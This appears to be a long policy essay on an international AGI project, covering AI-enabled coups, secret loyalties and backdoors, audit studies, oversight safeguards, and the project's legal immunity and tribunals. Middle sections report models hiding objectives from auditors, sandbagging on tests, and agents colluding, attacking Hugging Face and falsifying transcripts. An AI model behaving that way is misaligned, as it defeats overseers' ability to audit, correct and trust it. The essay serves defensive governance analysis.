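The fullest study of this danger is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It examines how a few people could seize control of a country using AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. It identifies three risk factors: AI workers openly loyal to an institution's leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest capabilities.

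### Why plotters have needed other people

Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Coup plotters need soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and sometimes these people refuse. In August 1991, commanders of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed on its third day. People who won't openly refuse may still warn a journalist or a member of parliament.

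If a plot needs 50 people and each has a 5% chance of refusing or leaking, the chance that all 50 cooperate is about 8%. If AI systems do most of the work and only three people need to know, the chance rises to about 86%. These figures are only illustrative because real people influence one another, but they show why a smaller conspiracy is much safer for the plotters.

Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, if the software were as efficient as the human brain. That would be more than enough to replace a project's staff. The AI systems could refuse bad orders, perhaps more reliably than frightened employees, but only if the people training them wanted them to.

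### Open loyalty to the leadership

In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to have ethical limits too, but managers argue that such limits would slow the work. The system will then obey unethical orders as long as they are legal, which might include an order to make the next model secretly loyal to the chief executive.

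A joint project is probably less likely than today's competing companies to build an AI that is openly loyal to one person. Several governments would have to accept the AI's written rules, and most of them would object to rules that put one person first. The director would also have no army, and so couldn't argue, as a president can, that military AI should obey its commander in chief.

Telling an AI to follow the law is less helpful in an organization that is immune to lawsuits and works in several countries, so the charter would have to specify which law applies and who interprets it. The choice of director also matters. On a plain reading of MacAskill's draft treaty, the United States could appoint the managers by itself, so a president who wanted a loyal director could probably get one.

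### Secret loyalty

A backdoor is a simpler kind of tampering than a secret loyalty. It makes a model misbehave in response to a fixed trigger, whereas a model with a sophisticated secret loyalty would decide when and how to help the person it served.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed frontier model that consulted one individual's views before answering some political questions. This is probably xAI's Grok 4, which users found searching for Elon Musk's opinions in July 2025. xAI said that the model had inferred that it should match the company's views, and changed the model's instructions. The case shows that a model can favor its owner, but it isn't evidence that anyone planted a loyalty.

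Forethought worries most about a chief executive who tells an AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, until a government or army deployed one. This would be hard today, because many people work on each model and might notice. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* suggests that such attacks could be catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research.

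A joint project probably raises this risk. A government could use one company's models to check another's if there were several leading developers. In a joint project, Forethought points out, no outsider would know as much about planting or detecting loyalties in AI systems, and the systems that carried out the project's own audits might be disloyal themselves. Every member government would also depend on the same supplier.

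The mix of nationalities would help to some extent, because a Japanese engineer has little reason to keep quiet about a model that secretly favors the United States. But this works only if people from different countries can see the same work, and the MAGIC proposal would put scientists in separate compartments to prevent leaks. The mix would also do little against plotters from different countries who shared an ambition. And with more members, more governments would have their own people inside and might be tempted to use them to make the model secretly favor their country.

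Several governments could, however, test the models independently. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Conflict of interest* notes that the only US agencies able to look for secret loyalties belong to the executive branch, which also has enormous leverage over the laboratories. If a president wanted a model to have a secret loyalty, those agencies would be poor judges. Testers from other member states wouldn't answer to the president, but they would still need a way to detect the loyalty.

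### How often auditors find a hidden objective

Researchers showed in 2024 that backdoors could survive ordinary safety training. More recent experiments test whether auditors can find a hidden objective without knowing what it is.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the way developers score AI systems, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages.

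Sheshadri and colleagues then ran a much larger test with 56 models. They planted 14 behaviors, using four training methods for each, and trained the models not to confess. One behavior was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator, built on Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 model, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses after each examination and succeeded if any of them was right.

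Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied loyalty to a person. They trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, to encourage extreme acts that would help a particular politician. The models showed this loyalty about 70% of the time in situations meant to activate it, and almost never otherwise. The auditors questioned the models in five ways, without examining their weights, and collected 30 answers from each model with each method.

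| Study | What the auditors had | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Ordinary conversation | 36% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Conversation and the best additional tool | 58% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | The hardest group of models, averaged over all tools | 22% |
| Lamerton and Roger | Questioning, without knowing whom the model served | 0% |
| Lamerton and Roger | Questioning, knowing only what activated the loyalty | 0% |
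| Lamerton and Roger | Questioning, knowing only whom the model served | 0–17%, depending on the model and method |

The second study's samples are small, and its best result, 17%, is 5 answers out of 30. The first study's scoring is generous, since an auditor in practice who named ten possible problems would still have to work out which one was real. But much stronger investigators than Haiku 4.5 were available, and they might find more.

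Access to the weights didn't solve the problem in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, where tools that examined the model's internal workings did worse overall than the best tools for questioning it. Checking the training data looks more promising. When Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor read samples of the data, it picked out planted examples, though less precisely when they were rarer.

All these models are much weaker than an AGI would be, and their hidden behaviors are fairly simple. An AGI that understood the audit and tried to pass it could be much harder to catch. Researchers also know they planted a hidden behavior, so the experiments can't show how many hidden loyalties auditors would miss in models that everyone believes have none.

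Outside auditors would therefore need the project's training data and code as well as its finished models. But the plotters might control that material, and *A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns that an attacker with access to the training process could also compromise the monitoring system.

A laboratory can fail to notice what its own agents are doing, even without a plot. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in July, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had received a security alert on June 27 but let the test continue. It did not connect its agents to the attack until July 20, a week after it happened and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

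### Exclusive access

An exclusive mandate would, by design, confine the strongest capabilities to one project, and access could then narrow further within it. Forethought expects developers to restrict dangerous capabilities to fewer employees, and senior leaders to demand exceptions for themselves. Once AI can do the research, most human researchers will no longer need access.

Leaders might also conceal how capable their systems are. Forethought suggests leaders could tell a secretly loyal model to do badly on tests. In a 2025 experiment that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, auditors who could only question models from outside couldn't reliably tell which ones were hiding their abilities. A few months of concealment could be very valuable, since Forethought thinks an advanced system might do a month's or even a year's worth of human thinking in a day.

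Competing companies release models partly because they want customers, but a joint project without competitors could wait. It therefore raises the risk that a small group inside the project will have exclusive access to the best systems, unless the member governments insist on using those systems themselves. Each government, as a part owner, would have a reason to ask what the newest model could do.

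### Secrecy and theft

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025) that secrecy would leave a few dozen people to judge whether AGI systems were safe, and even fewer to decide what to do about their concerns. He guessed that companies typically had a new capability for three to nine months before announcing it, and predicted that they would hide AGI for longer.

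He expects the leaders to tell the White House, because a president who knows the secret will see a whistleblower as a traitor. In a joint project, they would have to win over several heads of government, any of whom might object. But all those governments could agree to hide the secret from their parliaments and citizens.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, hid its work from most of Congress but not from the Soviet Union. One of the Soviet spies, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had come to Los Alamos with the British mission. The case supports Kokotajlo's point that secrecy may work better against a country's own legislature than against its rivals. A joint project could face a similar risk of espionage, since each member would have to trust the others' vetting of their staff.

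The main objection to openness is that it makes theft easier. Every outsider with access is another person to bribe or hack, and details of how a model works could help someone build a copy. Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would intensify the race, but he now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, he says security experts at major AI companies have told him that China has probably already penetrated those companies. This claim is secondhand, and a spy who can read internal reports may not be able to steal the weights.

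As a compromise, he proposes publishing what the systems can do and the arguments for their safety while keeping the weights secret. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get closely monitored access to the models. He concedes that this would let some bad actors learn things sooner, and that the same few people would still make the decisions.

The compromise may suit a joint project better than a company. The project would have no legal competitor at the frontier to benefit from what it published about its capabilities. Theft of the weights would be more serious, since the thief could very quickly end the project's monopoly. Outside researchers could expose hidden capabilities and weak safety arguments, but they might easily miss a narrow secret loyalty, because questioning alone rarely uncovers one.

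### Rules, logs and second signatures

Forethought recommends that developers write rules that forbid their AI systems from helping with a coup, getting around security or planting a secret loyalty. A joint project's charter could ban AI loyalty to any one person, so that a director couldn't quietly remove the ban. Such rules work best against open loyalty. Engineers retrain models often, and any retraining could produce a version that ignores the rules.

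Logging every use of the systems would make misuse easier to trace. Reviewers would have to look for patterns over many sessions, because planning a coup can resemble ordinary lobbying, and looking for security flaws is the first step in both attacking and defending a network. AI companies already log far more activity than people can read, and Anthropic's staff look at only a tiny fraction of even the transcripts that its systems flag. Logs can also be false. OpenAI's agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. The project should therefore keep copies of its logs in several countries, where neither its staff nor its AI systems could change them.

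*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that defenders have an advantage over anyone who tampers from outside the training process. The attacker has to get past access controls that the defenders run, and may leave traces in the logs, the data or the code's change history. Defenders have less of an advantage over a director or chief engineer, who may run the controls.

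Two-person authorization is meant to deal with such insiders. Suppose 2% of the staff would join a plot, and the project randomly chooses a second person to approve each sensitive change. A plotter has a 2% chance of getting a willing partner on each attempt, but about a 51% chance of getting at least one in 35 attempts, so every refusal has to trigger an investigation. The rule is nearly useless if plotters can choose their own partners, or if the second person approves code without understanding it. Choosing the second person from another country would help, provided the director couldn't fire them for refusing.

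Forethought also suggests giving different human teams control of different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work. It further suggests taking a digital fingerprint of each finished model, a short code calculated from the weights, and storing it in several places. If someone later changes the weights, a new fingerprint won't match the stored copies. This check can't detect a loyalty that was already in the model when the fingerprint was taken.

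Forethought acknowledges that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, but thinks they would still help because some people will seize power only if it is easy. A director would find safeguards in a treaty harder to remove than a company's internal policies, though a government that controlled the board could choose not to enforce them.

### Access for several parties

Forethought recommends different levels of access for different AI capabilities. Employees and auditors should be able to use AI that does AI research, so that nobody can plant loyalties that others lack the means to detect. Hacking capabilities should go first to the people who protect critical systems. Strategic advice should be widely available, including to opposition parties and foreign governments. Military capabilities should not be widely shared, but several public bodies should oversee them.

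In a joint project, this would stop one government or director from being the only user of the best systems. It wouldn't protect users from a model with a secret loyalty, and could make such a model more damaging. If all nine founders in MacAskill's plan used the same compromised model, nine governments would be taking advice from a system that secretly served one person.

For this reason Forethought wants armies to use AI from several independent projects. They can't do that with frontier AI if the joint project has an exclusive mandate to build it. The project's members could instead have two teams in different countries train separate models, with their own code and data, and use each model to check the other. Each team would have less computing power, and the two would have to avoid sharing staff and tools, which is difficult in an organization that governments created to pool them.

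## Immunity from lawsuits and the lack of a court

The safeguards against a takeover from inside rely on the project's own staff and member governments. An outsider harmed by the project would normally sue, but governments usually give the international organizations they create immunity from lawsuits, and no international court hears claims from the public against such organizations in general.

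Suppose a joint project with its headquarters and main data centers in the United States sells an AI agent to a private hospital in Brazil, which isn't a member. The agent orders drugs and calculates doses. Engineers at headquarters release an update without testing it properly, the agent begins to confuse milligrams with micrograms, and several patients die. The hospital pays their families $20 million, and its director wants the project to reimburse it.

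### Why organizations have immunity

An organization that belongs to many governments needs some protection from the courts of any one of them. Otherwise, a judge in the host state could freeze its bank accounts or order it to hand over its code, which might benefit the host's government. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights called immunity essential for keeping organizations free from "unilateral interference by individual governments".

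Absolute immunity blocks every lawsuit against an organization unless it agrees to be sued. Functional immunity covers only what the organization needs for its work. Restrictive immunity, which many countries apply to foreign governments, covers public acts such as issuing a regulation, but not commercial ones such as buying cement.

Functional immunity can be almost as broad as absolute immunity in practice. An organization may act only for the purposes in its charter, so its lawyers can describe nearly everything it does as part of its function. The UN Charter sets a functional standard, giving the UN the immunities "necessary for the fulfilment of its purposes". The United Nations (1946) repeated this standard in the preamble of a convention that protects the UN from every form of legal process unless the UN expressly waives immunity, and courts have treated that protection as absolute.

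In the United States, the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 gives organizations that the president designates the same immunity from lawsuits as foreign governments. The president can limit or withdraw an organization's immunity by executive order. An American president could therefore pressure the joint project by threatening to expose it to lawsuits, unless a treaty protected it separately. Headquarters agreements between an organization and its host state often add such protection, with local exceptions.

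### Suing in the host state

The hospital's director would probably sue first in the United States, where the engineers made the mistake. The closest precedent involves the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to companies. In 2008 it lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant near the port of Mundra in Gujarat, India. Local residents sued the IFC in Washington in 2015. They said that the plant had damaged their health, environment and livelihoods, and that the IFC had kept paying out the loan without enforcing its environmental conditions.

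Lower courts dismissed the case because they thought organizations had almost absolute immunity. In February 2019 the Supreme Court disagreed, seven to one. Congress had tied organizations' immunity to that of foreign governments, which had since lost their immunity for many commercial activities. The Court concluded that organizations had lost it too.

The residents still lost, because the commercial exception requires a lawsuit to be "based upon" activity in the United States. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2021), the D.C. Circuit found that the core of their complaint was how the plant's owner had built and run it in India, even assuming that the plant would not have existed without the IFC's money. The judges compared the case to one in which a traveler bought a rail pass in the United States and a train in Austria injured her. The Supreme Court declined to hear the residents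 again in April 2022, according to SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2022).

The hospital's case would be somewhat stronger because the project would run the agent itself, on machines in the United States, whereas an Indian company ran the power plant. The director's lawyers could argue that the faulty act took place in the data center, and the D.C. Circuit stressed that its ruling covered only the complaint before it. The project's lawyers would reply that the update harmed nobody until a nurse in Brazil gave the wrong dose. A hospital in Ohio wouldn't have this problem, since both the mistake and the deaths would have happened in the United States.

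The founders could also block such lawsuits completely. In its 2019 ruling, the Supreme Court interpreted the default rule in an American statute and noted that an organization's charter can set a different level of immunity. If the United States agreed to a charter with absolute immunity and made it binding in American courts, a judge would have to dismiss even the Ohio hospital's claim.

### The right to a court in Europe

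If the headquarters were in Germany, the director could invoke the right to a court under the European Convention on Human Rights. Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy, two British programmers, invoked it against the European Space Agency (ESA). They had worked at its operations center in Darmstadt since 1977 on contracts with outside firms. When the arrangement ended in 1990, they sued ESA, arguing that German law made them its employees. ESA claimed immunity, its council refused to waive it, and the German courts dismissed the case.

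The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Germany had not violated the men's rights. The judges gave weight to whether the two men had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting those rights, and decided that they did, because they could have gone to ESA's independent appeals board or claimed damages from the firms that had hired them out. The European Commission of Human Rights had earlier reached the same result by only 17 votes to 15.

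The ruling gives organizations a reason to set up complaints procedures. Courts in Belgium and France have since refused immunity to organizations that left employees without an adequate one. The hospital's director might hope that courts would do the same for her, since a staff appeals board wouldn't help her. But European judges have been less willing to help outsiders, as the Srebrenica case shows.

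Waite and Kennedy also relied on a clause in an earlier agreement that sent some staff disputes to German courts. ESA's predecessor had signed the agreement, and two German courts held that it didn't bind ESA because ESA was a new organization. Germany's highest labor court left that question open and ruled that the clause didn't cover the men anyway. MacAskill's draft treaty is interim, so its members would need to ensure that any promise to accept lawsuits also bound the permanent organization.

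### Suing at home, or suing a member state

Brazil wouldn't have signed the project's charter, so it might have no duty to respect the project's immunity. Lawyers disagree about whether organizations have immunity in countries that never joined them. If a Brazilian judge awarded the hospital $20 million, the director could have trouble collecting it, because the project's data centers and most of its money would be abroad, where they would probably be immune from seizure. She might be able to seize fees that other Brazilian customers owed to the project, but the project could respond by cutting off service to Brazil.

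If Brazil joined later, it would gain a vote, but the other members would probably require it to grant the project immunity. The hospital would then lose its best chance of having a court hear its case.

The director could instead sue a member government, if that government was partly to blame. Relatives of people killed at Srebrenica had some success with this approach. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 Muslim men and boys after capturing the town, a UN-declared safe area guarded by Dutch peacekeepers. In 2007 relatives sued the UN and the Netherlands in a Dutch court. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the UN's immunity in 2012. The European Court of Human Rights rejected the relatives' complaint a year later, holding that the lack of any other remedy doesn't automatically remove immunity. That weakens the test from Waite and Kennedy's case, at least for military operations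 under the UN Security Council.

Immunity did not block claims against the Dutch state in its own courts. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held the state partly liable for the deaths of about 350 men who had taken shelter in the Dutch base, because its troops hadn't given them the choice of staying there during the evacuation. The state had to pay only 10% of the damages, because the court estimated that the men would have had a 10% chance of surviving if they had been given that choice.

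The hospital might succeed with a similar claim if engineers on loan from one government had released the update on that government's orders. If they had acted on the project director's orders instead, that government would have a good defense.

### The International Court of Justice and state responsibility

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) can't hear the hospital's claim, because only states can be parties to its cases. Brazil could take up the hospital's complaint, but it couldn't sue the project there either, since the project isn't a state. Brazil could sue individual member states if they had accepted the court's jurisdiction and had themselves broken international law.

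The UN convention partly gets around this. If the UN and a member disagree about the convention, the UN can ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion that both sides agree to accept as decisive. A joint project's charter could include a similar clause, though the project would need the UN General Assembly's permission to request opinions itself. ESA's treaty offers a simpler model. According to the European Court of Human Rights, any ESA member can go to an international arbitration tribunal over damage that ESA has caused. But Brazil could use such a clause only if it were a member of the project or if the charter extended the clause to non-members.

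Immunity doesn't make harmful conduct lawful. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2011, an international organization is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations, and it must make full reparation. When a government lends staff to an organization, responsibility for what they do generally depends on who had effective control over that conduct.

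These rules may not help the hospital much. The articles aren't a treaty, and few cases have tested them. A careless software update may also break a contract or national negligence law without breaching any duty under international law.

Member states also aren't generally liable just because they belong to the organization. The articles make an exception if a member accepts responsibility, leads the victim to rely on it, or uses the organization to get around its own obligations. For example, the International Tin Council, which more than twenty governments had set up to stabilize the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. Britain's highest court ruled in 1989 that creditors couldn't make the members pay. The members later settled for about £180 million.

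### The project's own claims procedure

With no outside court available, the director would have to ask the project itself for compensation. Section 29 of the 1946 convention addresses such claims against the UN by requiring it to provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for private-law disputes, such as those over contracts or injuries.

The UN's response to the cholera epidemic in Haiti shows how little protection this duty can provide. In October 2010, sewage from a base of Nepalese peacekeepers contaminated a river system. More than 800,000 people fell ill over the following years, and nearly 10,000 died. The UN's agreement with Haiti provided for a claims commission, but the UN never set one up, in Haiti or in any other peacekeeping mission.

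Some 5,000 cholera victims filed claims with the UN in 2011. In 2013 it refused to consider them, saying they would require a review of political and policy matters. Victims then sued in New York and lost. An American appeals court held in 2016 that the UN keeps its immunity even if it fails to provide the settlement procedure that the convention requires. That December, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologized for the UN's response and proposed a $400 million plan to fight cholera and help those affected, but governments contributed only a small fraction of the money.

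A joint project could use the same argument against the hospital by calling the update's release a policy decision about deployment. The charter should therefore define which claims the project must hear, and let someone outside the project decide whether a claim qualifies.

The Indian residents did get a hearing from the IFC's own watchdog, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), after fishing communities complained to it in 2011. Its 2013 audit found that the IFC had broken its own rules in seven areas, including its review of environmental risks, handling of air quality, and consultation with people who fished there. In *Statement by Jin-Yong Cai regarding CAO Audit of Tata Mundra*, Cai (2013) wrote for the IFC's management that it had taken on board many of the audit's "suggestions". IFC (2014) similarly welcomed its "good practice suggestions". The CAO could not make its findings binding,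 so management could treat them as advice.

The IFC's plan consisted largely of studies by the power company. CAO's *Third Monitoring Report* (2025) found that the company had carried out most of them, but that the studies hadn't resolved the problems in the audit. For example, a survey of 21 villages described people's circumstances after the plant opened without establishing how the plant had affected them. The company repaid its loan early in 2018, and the IFC took no further action. When CAO closed the case in 2025, fourteen years after the first complaint, it called the process "unsatisfactory" for the communities (CAO, 2025).

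Investigators who visited in March 2025 thought most of the complaints probably stemmed from the combined effects of a large industrial zone, which includes a second big coal plant and a major port. But they thought the IFC's project had probably caused several harms itself, including severe coastal erosion near its cooling-water outlet. They also identified measures that would help, such as a system that reuses the cooling water. By then the IFC no longer had a loan it could use to press the company.

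The lawsuit also delayed the watchdog's last report. CAO had finished a draft in early 2019, but held it back because the residents were suing the IFC in American courts. The Centre for Financial Accountability (2025), an Indian campaign group, accused it of concealing crucial evidence from the Supreme Court. The delay deprived the residents of a useful public finding, but it probably didn't change the result, because CAO had already published two critical monitoring reports and the American courts never examined whether the IFC had been negligent.

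### The case for keeping immunity

Without immunity, a joint project might face contradictory orders from courts in nine member states. One judge could order it to release information about a model while another forbade the release. Claimants could demand design documents as evidence, which might help someone steal or copy the systems. An exclusive mandate would also give some very rich companies a reason to sue, because it would stop them from training their best models.

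The risk of capture is a stronger argument for immunity. If the largest funder already hosted half the computing power, it would gain another means of control if its judges could decide what the project did. Independent judges might resist political pressure, but they would still apply laws that the funder's legislature alone could change.

Experience since 2019 suggests that limited exceptions to immunity don't have to paralyze an organization. After a district judge dismissed the Indian residents' case again in 2020, EJIL: Talk!'s *Jam v IFC before the D.C. District Court* argued that almost no lawsuits would succeed. That is reassuring for organizations, but it also means the Supreme Court's ruling gave victims less than it seemed to.

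Restrictive immunity could ease some of the worry about lawsuits from rival companies. Selling an agent to a hospital is plainly commercial, while enforcing a treaty's limit on training looks much more like government regulation, so a court could hear the hospital's claim and dismiss a rival's challenge to the limit. The fear of interference justifies keeping the project out of one country's courts, but not out of every court.

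### Waivers, arbitration and insurance

A charter could waive immunity in advance for specified claims, such as injury or property damage caused by a commercial product. ESA's treaty makes an exception for traffic accidents caused by ESA vehicles. It also requires ESA's council to waive immunity when immunity would impede justice and waiving it would not harm ESA's interests. But the council makes that judgment itself, and it refused to waive immunity for Waite and Kennedy.

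The D.C. Circuit stood by an earlier decision that the IFC had not waived immunity for the residents' claims, even though the IFC's founding treaty provides that "actions may be brought" against it in certain courts. A joint project's charter would therefore have to state explicitly that immunity doesn't apply, and specify the claims and courts covered.

Compulsory arbitration would keep disputes away from national judges. The hospital's contract could send any dispute to independent arbitrators. Courts in most countries will enforce arbitrators' awards against ordinary companies, but the project would also have to waive its immunity from enforcement, or it could lose the case and refuse to pay. The patients' families haven't signed the contract, so the charter would need to give them a separate right to arbitration.

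Insurance could pay victims faster, especially if they didn't have to prove that anyone was careless. It would work well for the hospital's $20 million claim but not for a catastrophe. A 1% annual chance of a $500 billion disaster would mean an average loss of $5 billion a year. A rich project could afford that as a premium, but no insurer could pay out $500 billion. American nuclear operators have a shared scheme that covers about $16 billion for a serious accident. Member states would have to guarantee the rest, and putting that guarantee in the charter would avoid the problem that the tin creditors had.

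### A standing tribunal

A permanent tribunal could hear claims from anyone the project harmed, without putting the project under a single country's control. The European Union has a similar system, in which people can sue its institutions for damages in its own courts. Judges for a joint project would need long terms the board couldn't shorten and funding it couldn't withhold. They would also need access to the project's logs and technical experts, and the power to issue urgent orders.

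*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposes a weaker body called an "Adjudicator". It would settle disputes between member states and hear cases from countries without adequate laws of their own, for example on liability. The paper also proposes a joint laboratory that alone could train and run AI above a set level of risk. A political council would authorize the laboratory's work, and an agency would write safety standards.

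The hospital might be able to use the Adjudicator if Brazil's liability law didn't cover AI agents. However, Cass-Beggs and colleagues don't specify whether a private party could bring a case, or whether the laboratory could be a defendant. The Adjudicator would also only recommend remedies and penalties to the council, which would have authorized the model that caused the harm and so would be deciding whether to punish the results of its own decision. The proposal is preliminary, and this could be fixed by making the Adjudicator's rulings binding on the council and the laboratory.

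### Following a national regulator

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, is the best precedent for putting an international project under a national safety regulator. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. ITER has immunity, but Article 14 of its 2006 founding agreement requires it to follow French law on matters such as nuclear safety, radiation protection and licensing.

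The French nuclear safety authority enforced this duty in January 2022, when it refused to let ITER begin welding together the main sections of its reactor vessel until the project had dealt with concerns that included radiation shielding. A regulator with licensing power can therefore act before anyone is hurt, whereas courts became involved in the Haiti and Srebrenica cases only after thousands had died.

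An AGI project would be harder to regulate in this way. France had decades of experience with nuclear reactors when it agreed to host ITER. If an AGI project had an exclusive mandate, no national regulator would have comparable experience with frontier AI, and any regulator would depend on the project for much of its information. Governments would also care more about which country regulated the project. ITER's members may accept delays to an experiment, but members of an AGI project might suspect an American regulator of delaying a model to win a trade dispute.

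They could reduce this risk by limiting the regulator to the safety rules in the charter and letting the tribunal review its decisions. They could also give regulators in several host states authority over the data centers on their own territory. A model that one regulator stopped might then keep running elsewhere, unless the charter made a stop in one country apply everywhere until the tribunal reviewed it.

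### What a judgment could achieve

A realistic chance of having to pay for harm would give the project a reason to be careful. Suppose an untested update has a 1% chance of causing $20 million in harm, an expected loss of $200,000. If the project knew it would have to pay, a $100,000 test would be worth the money. If victims had only a 10% chance of collecting, the project's expected cost would fall to $20,000, and the test would no longer be worth the money. A project with nearly unlimited government money might not respond to such incentives, but a public trial could still embarrass its managers and reveal mistakes.

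Courts can also restrain governments that act on an organization's behalf. In the Kadi case, the EU's highest court struck down European measures that carried out UN sanctions, although it had no power over the UN itself. Judges in member states might refuse to enforce the project's limits on other developers if those limits violated basic rights.

Slowness is a serious weakness of legal remedies. Waite and Kennedy spent about eight years arguing about immunity, and the Indian residents spent seven. The Srebrenica relatives waited twelve years for a final ruling against the Netherlands. An AGI project could replace its models many times in that time, and a hospital that finally won would probably receive compensation over a system no longer in use. A tribunal could issue emergency orders within days, but only if someone outside the project knew about the danger in time.

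Money also can't undo some harms, such as a small group overthrowing a government or thieves copying model weights. A court could order the project to shut down a dangerous system before that happened, but it would have no staff in the data centers to enforce the order. If the managers refused to obey, someone else would have to cut off the power or disable the chips.

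## Charter limits, acts beyond powers, and expiry dates

Any tribunal would need a rule to judge the project by. Victims of a faulty update can point to the harm they suffered, but a member state that objects to a new activity may not have suffered any yet. Its best argument would be that the activity is ultra vires, meaning outside the powers the charter grants.

States rarely face the objection that they acted beyond their powers in international law, because they have a general authority to act. An international organization has only the powers that its members gave it for a particular purpose, which the International Court of Justice (1996) calls the "principle of speciality". For example, a fisheries commission can set catch limits, but it can't start a space program.

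Charters rarely list everything an organization needs to do, so judges also recognize implied powers. In the classic statement, *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the International Court of Justice held that the UN has powers its Charter doesn't mention if they are "essential to the performance of its duties". A lot depends on how strictly a judge reads "essential". An AGI project with a duty to protect its model weights would obviously need the power to hire guards. If it also had a duty to preserve its monopoly, its lawyers could argue that it needed to inspect private data centers, and then to spy on those that refused.

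### Four opinions of the International Court of Justice

The court has considered the limits of organizations' powers mostly in advisory opinions, which UN bodies request and which usually don't bind anyone.

The 1949 opinion came after a Zionist militant group assassinated Folke Bernadotte, a Swedish diplomat and UN mediator, in Jerusalem. The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could itself claim compensation from a state responsible for injuring one of its agents, both for its own losses and for the victim's. The court said it could claim for both. It reasoned that the UN couldn't work effectively if every claim required joint action by 58 or more foreign ministries, and that agents who had to rely on their own governments for protection might lose their independence.

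The judges were unanimous about the UN's own losses, but four of the fifteen dissented about the victim's losses. One of them, the American judge Green Hackworth, argued that an implied power must help carry out a power the charter expressly grants, not just serve the organization's general purposes. His test would restrain an AGI project much more than the majority's, because a project without an express power to inspect data centers couldn't derive a power to spy on them from its purpose alone.

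In 1960 the court found, by nine votes to five, that the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization (IMCO), now the International Maritime Organization, had not formed its Maritime Safety Committee lawfully. IMCO's charter reserved at least eight of the committee's fourteen seats for the largest ship-owning nations. The members had passed over Liberia and Panama, which ranked third and eighth by registered tonnage, because foreigners owned most of the ships that flew their flags. IMCO had asked for the court's opinion, and its members dissolved the committee in 1961 and elected a new one.

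The *Certain Expenses* opinion of 1962 concerned peacekeeping in the Congo and the Middle East. The Soviet Union refused to pay for either operation and France refused to pay for the Congo. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the costs were "expenses of the Organization", which the UN Charter obliges all members to share. The court answered yes by nine votes to five. It presumed that an action was within the UN's powers if it was appropriate for one of the UN's stated purposes. It also observed that the Charter gave no one final authority to interpret it, so each UN body had to judge its own powers, at least at first. The two governments still didn't pay, and in 1965 the United States gave up trying to suspend the votes of members that had fallen too far behind.

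The World Health Organization (WHO) later asked the International Court of Justice whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach international law, given the effects on health and the environment. The court refused to answer, by eleven votes to three, according to the United Nations' *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996). A UN agency can ask only about legal questions that arise within the scope of its activities. The court found that none of the 22 functions in the WHO's constitution covered the question, including the function of taking "all necessary action" to attain its objective. The WHO could prepare for the health effects of nuclear war, but those effects would be the same whether or not the attack was legal.

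The court ruled against the organization when the charter contained a detailed list, and in its favor when the question depended on broad purposes. This suggests that founders who want enforceable limits should write detailed lists into the charter, although four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the WHO's question was also unusually far outside its normal work.

Under the 1996 opinion, judges may also consider an organization's own practice when they interpret its charter, so members that let small excesses pass risk enlarging its legal powers. If an AGI project started advising armies and nobody objected for several years, its lawyers could cite those years as evidence that the charter allowed it. Founders could prevent this by stating in the charter that practice never enlarges the project's powers. Either way, a member that disliked a new activity should object in writing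 as soon as it began.

Someone also has to be able to put the question to the tribunal. In all four cases, the organization itself requested the opinion, after a vote. Under MacAskill's plan, the United States could probably use its majority to block such a request. A minority would be much better served by a charter that let any single member refer a dispute to the tribunal and suspended the disputed activity until the judges ruled.

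### Review by a member's own court

A national court can also decide that an international body has exceeded its powers. In May 2020 the German Constitutional Court ruled on a program under which the European Central Bank (ECB) had bought more than €2 trillion of bonds, mostly government debt. The EU's highest court had approved the purchases in 2018. The German judges refused, by seven votes to one, to follow that ruling. They held that the ECB had acted beyond its powers because it hadn't shown it had weighed the program's side effects, for instance on savers and house prices, against its monetary aims.

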